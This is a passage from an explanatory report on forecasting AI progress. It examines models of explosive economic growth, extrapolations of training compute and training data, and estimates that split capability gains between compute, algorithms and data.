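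Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas commonly cited estimates run from 170 million to 300 million or more. For 1500 it gives about 360 million, against estimates of roughly 425 million to 540 million. Population therefore grows almost fourfold over those fifteen centuries in the formula, but threefold at most in the estimates. The close fit von Foerster reported depended on which figures he had in 1960.

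The date of 2047 comes from extending a smooth curve, so it has no basis if history is a series of jumps. Another jump remains possible, and Hanson thought one fairly likely. But its size and timing would depend on what caused the earlier jumps, and two or three are too few to determine the cause.

### AI as the missing link

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on the mechanism in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate and enough to double output every two years and eight months. If AI systems could do essentially all the work that people do, a society could produce more workers by investing in computers and robots. More output would pay for more AI workers, and their ideas would raise output again. This would restore Kremer's second link, with investment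 in place of births. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible this century.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on how fast ideas become harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives a condition for it. In a simplified form, suppose machines do all research and

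output = A · K^γ

growth rate of A = c · K / A^β

where K is the stock of machines, a fixed share of output goes into building more of them, and human labour stays constant. The number γ is the percentage by which output rises when machines increase by 1 percent, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Growth then keeps accelerating if

β · (1 − γ) < 1

Bloom and colleagues, who found steeply falling productivity in chip research, put β at about 3 for the whole American economy. If γ is one-third, roughly capital's share today, the left-hand side is 2 and growth does not explode, even though machines do all the research. If machines also replace workers in producing goods, γ might rise to 0.9, with land and other fixed inputs making up the rest. The left-hand side is then 0.3, and output goes to infinity in finite time.

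That infinity is no more literal than von Foerster's. It means that growth would accelerate until something outside the equations stopped it. The argument doesn't depend on population figures from antiquity, so Garfinkel's objections, which undermine Roodman's date, hardly affect the condition on β and γ. The long historical record matters to Davidson's case mainly as a reply to people who think that a century and a half of fairly steady growth in rich countries makes any large acceleration unbelievable. Their view also relies on fitting a trend, and the data come from a time when AI workers did not exist.

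This kind of loop can also start without ideas spreading through the whole economy, because AI can speed up research on AI itself.

### Bottlenecks

The condition above assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Many economists doubt this. Aghion, Jones and Jones stress that growth may be limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

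Suppose the economy needs every task in fixed proportions and machines take over 90 percent of the work at almost no cost. People can then move to the remaining 10 percent, and output rises tenfold. If this takes 20 years, output grows about 12 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but well below Davidson's threshold. Once everyone has moved, output grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

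Automating 99 percent of the work would raise the ceiling to a hundredfold, and automating all of it would remove the ceiling. This is the main reply to the bottleneck argument, and it is strong if AI can do everything. It is weaker if some tasks stay with people because the law requires it or because customers prefer a human. Construction, the supply of raw materials and experiments that take months can also slow growth, even when no human workers are involved.

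Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine such counterarguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found most unlikely to be decisive, and judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. They did not think high confidence was justified, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how tight physical bottlenecks would be.

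In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for the mechanism in present-day data. If machines were starting to replace labour on the scale required, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising quickly. Nordhaus found that most such signs were missing. The test is useful because it can be repeated every few years, though it would give little warning if the change began only when AI passed some threshold of ability.

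More recent models build the feedback and the bottlenecks into the same equations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, released one called GATE in 2025. It links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can automate, and links automation back to investment. Its default settings produce growth far above historical rates. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can perform all valuable work. Computers take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output eventually grows in line with computing power, so growth would be explosive only if computing power grew explosively.

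Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti project a much slower path in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which appeared around the turn of 2026. They first used American data to estimate how automation had contributed to past growth. They found that its main benefit came from moving tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines, whose productivity improves quickly. They then let automation continue in both production and research. Growth accelerates in their model, but the tasks still left to people limit the gains. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher by 2060.

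Jones and Tonetti's model is causal, but its numbers come from decades when each wave of automation covered a limited set of tasks. If AI spreads to new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, those numbers will be too low, as Lucas argued about policy. GATE has the opposite weakness, because it must assume how much computing is needed to automate work that no computer has yet done. The models disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks and how much those tasks will limit output until it does, and neither can be estimated from a curve of past output.

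## Extrapolating training compute and training data

A forecast of world output takes decades to test, but enough time has already passed to test two forecasts about the inputs to AI. One was about the computing power that developers use to train their largest models, and the other was about the text they train them on.

### The 2018 compute trend and what it would cost

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 post by OpenAI, estimated that the training compute of prominent AI systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and the end of 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. The post attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and a smaller part to better chips.

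The researchers thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but warned that past growth wasn't enough to predict how long it would last. They expected cost to limit it eventually. They considered the absolute limits far away, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. That is about 200,000 times as much, and a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows by that factor in five years.

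Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *AI and Compute* how quickly costs would rise if the trend continued. They based the price of compute on what Google charged for the use of its AI chips. At that price, training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million with the chips running at full speed. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a model costing over $450 million. The projected cost would pass the $13 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023, the yearly cost of the Apollo programme (2.2 percent of national output) in October 2024, and the entire output of the United States in June 2026.

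Assuming that computing gets cheaper hardly changed the last date. It became November 2026 if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every four years, and May 2027 if it doubles every two years. Training compute on the trend line doubles about seven times in two years, so halving the price of computation in that time offsets only one of those doublings.

The supply of chips implied a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated, probably generously, that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, training a single model that followed the trend would have required every such chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date by one year. The conclusion that growth had to slow within a few years therefore held even if the inputs were badly wrong.

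The compute used in the largest training runs has grown more slowly than the 2018 trend line projected. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending the 2018 line to that month gives roughly a thousand times as much.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what came next. They expected progress to depend less on growing compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to invest in talent rather than just trying to outspend rivals on computing. But the training compute of leading language models continued to grow, by about fivefold a year. Someone can prove that elevenfold growth must end without knowing whether growth will slow to fivefold or stop.

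### How the choice of models and years moved the slope

Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun, because GPT-3 was well below the trend line. Whether growth had slowed depended on which systems one counted. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, whereas OpenAI had based its trend on 15. It found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. It also cites Alex Lyzhov, who compared only the largest systems and found that growth had nearly stalled, since GPT-3 used just 1.5 times as much compute as the largest system of 2017. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the latest rate, which covers leading language models since 2020.

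| Source | Systems and period | Doubling time | Four years' growth at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 18,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 systems, September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 8,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 systems, September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 340-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems, September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 29-fold |
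| Lyzhov | Largest systems, 2018 to 2020 | Over 24 months | Less than 4-fold |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 600-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same slope as OpenAI from twice as many systems in the same years (second row), which shows that OpenAI had not miscounted. Adding the next four years of data changed the doubling time to 5.7 months. Those four years alone give 4.5 months, so the fit to the whole period shows slower growth than the fit to either part. This is possible because the line fitted to the later years starts about 20 times lower than where the line fitted to the earlier years ends. This drop suggests that the mix of systems in the data had changed. For systems from 2020 onwards, Sevilla and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement of which ones were notable.

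Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for why their result differed from OpenAI's. Either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large projects had split off in late 2015 and OpenAI had mixed the two groups together. They preferred the second explanation, partly because large companies had begun to spend far more than before, including an estimated $35 million on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The data only loosely supported this causal claim about funding, because the researchers picked out the large-scale group by eye and set its statistical threshold afterwards. They acknowledged that other interpretations were possible.

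A forecaster in 2022 who cared about the largest systems might well have chosen the ten-month doubling time, which would have greatly underestimated growth. From GPT-3 in mid-2020 to Grok 4 five years later, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, doubling every 5.7 months. Measured from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to the same endpoint, the doubling time is over eight months, because language models spent their first years catching up with the record set by game-playing systems.

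### Spending, cheaper chips and longer runs

Training compute is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

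Some of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run that lasts 1.4 times as long on the same chips costs about 1.4 times as much, which leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending on the clusters themselves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, also put the growth of investment in hardware at 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger clusters then account for a little over half of the growth in training compute, cheaper computation for a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. (Epoch puts the share of longer runs at about a third since 2018.)

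Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, the fivefold growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. Chip performance per dollar has improved in bursts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

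Spending is the largest contributor to growth in training compute and the one that depends most directly on people's decisions. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year and would grow only 1.4-fold a year if funding stopped growing. It projects a roughly 2,000-fold increase over the six years to 2028. At the lower rate, another increase of that size would take 22 years.

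### Compute as an effect of progress

Investors pay for compute because they expect it to lead to better models and more revenue. *Slowdown After 2028* says that a single training system would cost about $770 billion by 2030 on the current trend, which probably can't happen unless AI has become much more capable by then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. It says this growth both relied on the rising economic importance of AI and contributed to it.

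Compute is therefore partly an effect of the progress that forecasters use it to explain. In the hypothetical at the start, a capability score roughly tripled each year while compute quadrupled, and under model A, compute caused the whole rise in the score. Suppose instead that compute has no effect, that better methods alone raise the score, and that investors respond to every tenfold rise by buying 16 times as much compute. Compute would still quadruple every year, and model A would fit the data just as well. Nobody believes this extreme version, because developers who train models of several sizes by the same methods find that the larger ones do better. But a milder version could still lead forecasters to overestimate the effect of compute.

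Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and capital investment among the forecasting inputs that carry predictive information. They aren't independent evidence, though, because investment pays for most of the growth in compute. If investors are too optimistic, both will look strong.

Anyone who forecasts the effects of slower compute growth also has to explain the slowdown, because AI progress itself affects investment in compute. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This may be a reasonable estimate if an electricity shortage causes the slowdown. But if investors pull back because new models have disappointed them, the link between compute and capability has probably weakened already, and progress could slow by more than the model predicts.

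In 2026 the feedback pushed spending up. Anthropic increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing capacity. By the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, Epoch AI reports, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they don't measure training compute directly.

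### Power, chips and lead times

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how much training the electricity supply would allow. Companies had discussed single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A network of data centres across the United States might support up to 2 × 10³⁰. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations in mid-2030. That is about five times the most that one campus could support and close to the network's upper limit. Chip makers also face limits, including their capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit.

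Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow before developers reach such limits. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because a mistake would be expensive. They prefer to fund a smaller increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each increase takes longer than the last. Developers can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, a developer would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A simple extrapolation suggested that OpenAI's computing hardware would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times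 moved the estimate to about 2035.

The mechanism is plausible, but spending has not slowed yet. Epoch's extrapolation started from OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI planned a threefold increase for 2026. Anthropic avoided some of the construction time by renting xAI's finished Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals move chips between developers without adding to the total. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, a sign that supply was falling behind demand.

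The world's AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading developers' use of it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

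Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equivalent to about 3 percent of US output and a larger share than the Apollo program took. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year for total compute to grow fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030. Lohn and Musser's argument therefore also applies to this slower trend, but at a later date. Epoch's publications differ on how soon this will matter. *Trends in AI* describes the trends as appearing set to continue through 2030, while the May newsletter calls the growth of compute unsustainable unless AI soon transforms the economy.

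### The text that was supposed to run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) also compares growing demand with limited supply. The largest sets of training text had reached 2 trillion words and were doubling about every 16 months. The paper estimates that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, and that this stock was growing by only 4 to 5 percent a year.

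The 2022 paper "Will We Run Out of Data?" projected the size of training sets in two ways. The first extended the historical growth rate. The second started from projections of training compute and used an experimental finding that the best amount of text for training a language model grows with the square root of the compute budget, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. The median date for exhausting high-quality text was mid-2024 by the historical method and early 2024 by the compute method, and both 90 percent intervals ended in 2025. For low-quality text, which includes most of what people write online, the median dates were 2032 and 2040, respectively.

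Both methods used the same estimate of the stock of high-quality text, so their close agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would have been. Training sets grew about as large as projected. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 11 trillion words, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens. The 2022 estimate implied that there would not be enough high-quality text for training sets this large.

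Villalobos and colleagues had defined high-quality text by what was in existing training sets, which developers had put together when text was plentiful. As developers needed more, they built better filters and found useful material in web pages they would once have thrown away, which is one reason there was enough text.

Developers could also train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, though further passes helped less and less. At best, four passes would make 9 trillion words as useful as 36 trillion, which is two doublings, or about two and a half years of growth in training sets.

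Other developers made new text. For Qwen3, Alibaba used its earlier models to extract text from documents and to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, and code. The supply of synthetic text is not fixed, but developers must use compute to produce it and must check its quality.

Reinforcement learning further reduced the need for text. In the form that spread after 2024, a model attempts a problem many times and training rewards the successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Developers need good problems more than additional text to imitate, and they need compute to generate the attempts. A shortage of text therefore became a reason to buy more chips, which the square-root rule did not account for.

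Progress in AI capabilities did not slow down when training text was due to run out. Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without that training. The shortage may still have slowed progress, since nobody knows how fast models would have improved with unlimited text. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

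Villalobos and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They listed synthetic data, more efficient use of data and better ways of finding good text among bad as limitations of their analysis, and warned that their models probably did not capture how the field would develop. But they did not quantify these possibilities, so their projected dates did not account for them. The projections are open to Lucas's critique because they assumed that developers would keep the same habits as text became scarce, even though scarcity gave developers a strong reason to change. Lohn and Musser's limit was firmer because no change of habits would let a developer spend more on one model than the whole economy produces.

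In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total stock of public human text, adjusting for quality and repeated use. They now expected models to use the full supply between 2026 and 2032, or a year or two earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make the models cheaper to run. Adding private messages and posts on closed platforms would delay the date by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. This time they also judged that developers would probably overcome the shortage through synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training, so the new dates forecast when public text will run out and no longer when progress will slow.

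## Dividing AI progress between compute and algorithms

Better filters, synthetic text and reinforcement learning helped developers keep improving their models when fresh text was due to run out. Forecasters usually count such improvements, along with better model designs, as algorithmic progress. A method that reaches an old level of performance with a third of the compute has an algorithmic multiplier of three. Effective compute combines this with the growth of compute itself:

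effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows twofold to sixfold a year. If it grows threefold and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and training compute accounts for 59 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper computation, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year.

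In the equation for the hypothetical capability score, the multiplier grows by b/a orders of magnitude a year. This rate is zero for model A and 0.602 for model B. A rate of 0.602 is a fourfold gain each year, which is as much as compute contributes.

The accounting assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale, so on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a better method shifts the whole line left without changing its slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to estimate how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which is hard to observe. If capability depends only on the product of compute and the multiplier, it must respond equally to both, so the paper estimates the response to compute instead. It notes that this sets aside any tendency for algorithmic gains to vary with scale.

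### The multiplier in published language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the multiplier from the record of past models. They gathered over 400 models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of English text, and could use about 231 of them. For each they needed the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the size of the training set and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They started from a known relationship:

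L = P / N^α + Q / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, while P, Q, α and β are constants. (The original relationship also has a minimum loss, which they left out of most fits.) They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow at steady rates:

N_eff = N · e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates of algorithmic progress. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the algorithmic multiplier grows at rate n + d, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

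Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Over ten years, the central rate gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, with a range of 340-fold to 100-million-fold.

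Their own rough estimate of the gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 was 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew a millionfold. They called this extrapolation naive because their data contained no direct example of a gain even half as large. They also warned that better algorithms and larger models had tended to arrive together, so the two drivers were collinear, though less perfectly than in the capability example.

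The equation uses each model's date as a stand-in for the methods behind it, which treats all developers at a given time as equally skilled. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. For example, if small models tend to be published only when their methods are unusually good, the equation will understate the effect of compute and overstate the effect of time. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

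### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation experiments to look for the innovations that would explain a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They trained a small modern language model, swapped one component for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. For most swaps, it needed less than twice as much.

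Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over a pre-2017 design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. They then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: 2 for designs that use only part of the model on each word, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product was about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

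They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly and now underlies nearly all language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted the curve

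loss − 1.9 = constant · C^(−s)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent s was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C gives the Transformer's multiplier, which rises as C^0.39.

The 7.9-fold gain was for an easy performance target. The gain was 29-fold at a harder target and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2017. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope.

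A second gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. An influential 2020 study had advised putting most additional compute into larger models, and following that advice wastes more compute at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain in training efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold to correcting the balance between model size and training data, and 2.6-fold to everything else, all measured at the compute used for notable models in 2023. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on the amount of compute, and they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

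This total is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, but the extrapolation goes to 1.3 × 10²². Even with the curve anchored to the measured results, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger. Few researchers have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap, though an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale.

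### Gains that need both compute and a new method

Suppose researchers discover a method that is no better than the old one at today's scale, but whose multiplier grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.2, about half the exponent that the LSTM comparison implies. Developers adopt it at once, then increase training compute fourfold a year for ten years, or about a millionfold in total. The multiplier rises to 10^(6 × 0.2), or about 16. The table gives effective compute, which is the compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance.

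| | Original compute | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 1 million |
| New method | 1 | 16 million |

Counting the growth of compute first attributes a millionfold gain to compute and a 16-fold gain to the method. Counting the method first attributes the whole 16-million-fold gain to compute, because the method has no advantage at the original scale. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is 83 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

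The 16-fold gain needed both the method and the compute, so no further experiment could show how much of it belongs to each. Both people already agree on every number in the table. Collinearity is a different problem, because better data can separate two drivers that have grown together. One convention for dividing the gain, the Shapley value, averages each driver's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, which here gives compute 92 percent. Ho and colleagues used it in a 2024 paper and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance to scaling. The Shapley value treats the drivers evenly, but it doesn't describe what would happen if either changed.

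A fit that uses the date as a proxy for methods would show algorithms improving by 32 percent a year throughout the decade, although nobody discovered a new method after the first day. If compute then stopped growing, the fitted rate would imply another 16-fold gain over the next ten years, but the actual gain would be zero.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use only part of the model on each word. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

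Each way of dividing the gain is still useful for a different question. The top row of the table shows what developers would have achieved if they had spent the same money without the discovery. The first column shows how much the discovery helps someone who can't buy more compute, such as a small laboratory or a developer under a legal cap on compute. If compute will keep growing as before, a forecaster can use the total gain without dividing it.

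Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers the case of fixed compute, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. As compute rose historically, efficiency grew 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it grew 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that growth came from the Transformer. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore remain effective for longer than if efficiency steadily tripled each year.

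### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Loss on old text collections is a narrow measure of what models can do, but most tests of broader ability soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

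where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α_b is 1, a model one unit better should score 73 percent.

They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The data can't determine the units, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. (The published index uses a different scale.)

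Because the index is a single number, it can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. But the index contains no information about dates or compute, so researchers can compare it with both without assuming a relationship in advance.

On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To find the part due to algorithms, Ho and colleagues wrote

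capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

with k for the effect of compute and b for the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models in each generation differed in size but shared the same methods and data, so this is the kind of outside variation that the record of leading models lacks. The average k was 0.168, and at the frontier b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

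But each generation had only four models. Estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it contributes between a third and 55 percent of the rise in capability, depending on the generation used. The method also assumes k stays the same as algorithms improve, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge they lacked the data to test this.

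*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes a much larger share of frontier performance to compute, at 80 to 90 percent. The study related the scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 on a difficult multiple-choice exam to their training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, while the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold.

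That last figure is probably too high. Llama 2 70B, the first of the two top models, took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, so a 5,000-fold increase would mean the second used eight times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known training run. But even with a 600-fold increase, compute would account for about three-quarters of the growth in effective compute. The disagreement with the ECI estimate is partly about what counts as algorithmic. Mertens and colleagues separate the industry's shared progress from the advantages of particular developers, some of which were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. The ECI calculation includes both in b.

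### Better data counted as better algorithms

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as whatever compute does not explain. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the name is misleading because most of the remainder is better training data. Developers tailor their training data to the tasks they care about, using the same filters and synthetic text that eased the data shortage. Ho finds this persuasive, partly because model designs have changed too little to explain the measured gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

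Some of the gain attributed to algorithms may come from compute that the accounting leaves out. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

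Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

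Moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025 gave a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes, would give 44-fold. Crediting data with its full 12-fold leaves only about 1.25-fold for recipes. Crediting recipes with their full 3.7-fold leaves about fourfold for data, which makes the two look nearly equal. The study describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean their savings in compute multiply.

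The experiment probably understates the value of better recipes at the frontier. Small models benefit most from filtered text, while large ones can learn from text of mixed quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also points out that many improvements in model design mattered because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures or reducing memory use. In that case, new methods caused some of the growth in compute, but the usual accounting attributes their effect to compute.

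### The case for keeping the accounting

The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index and Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated as compute grows | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
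| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

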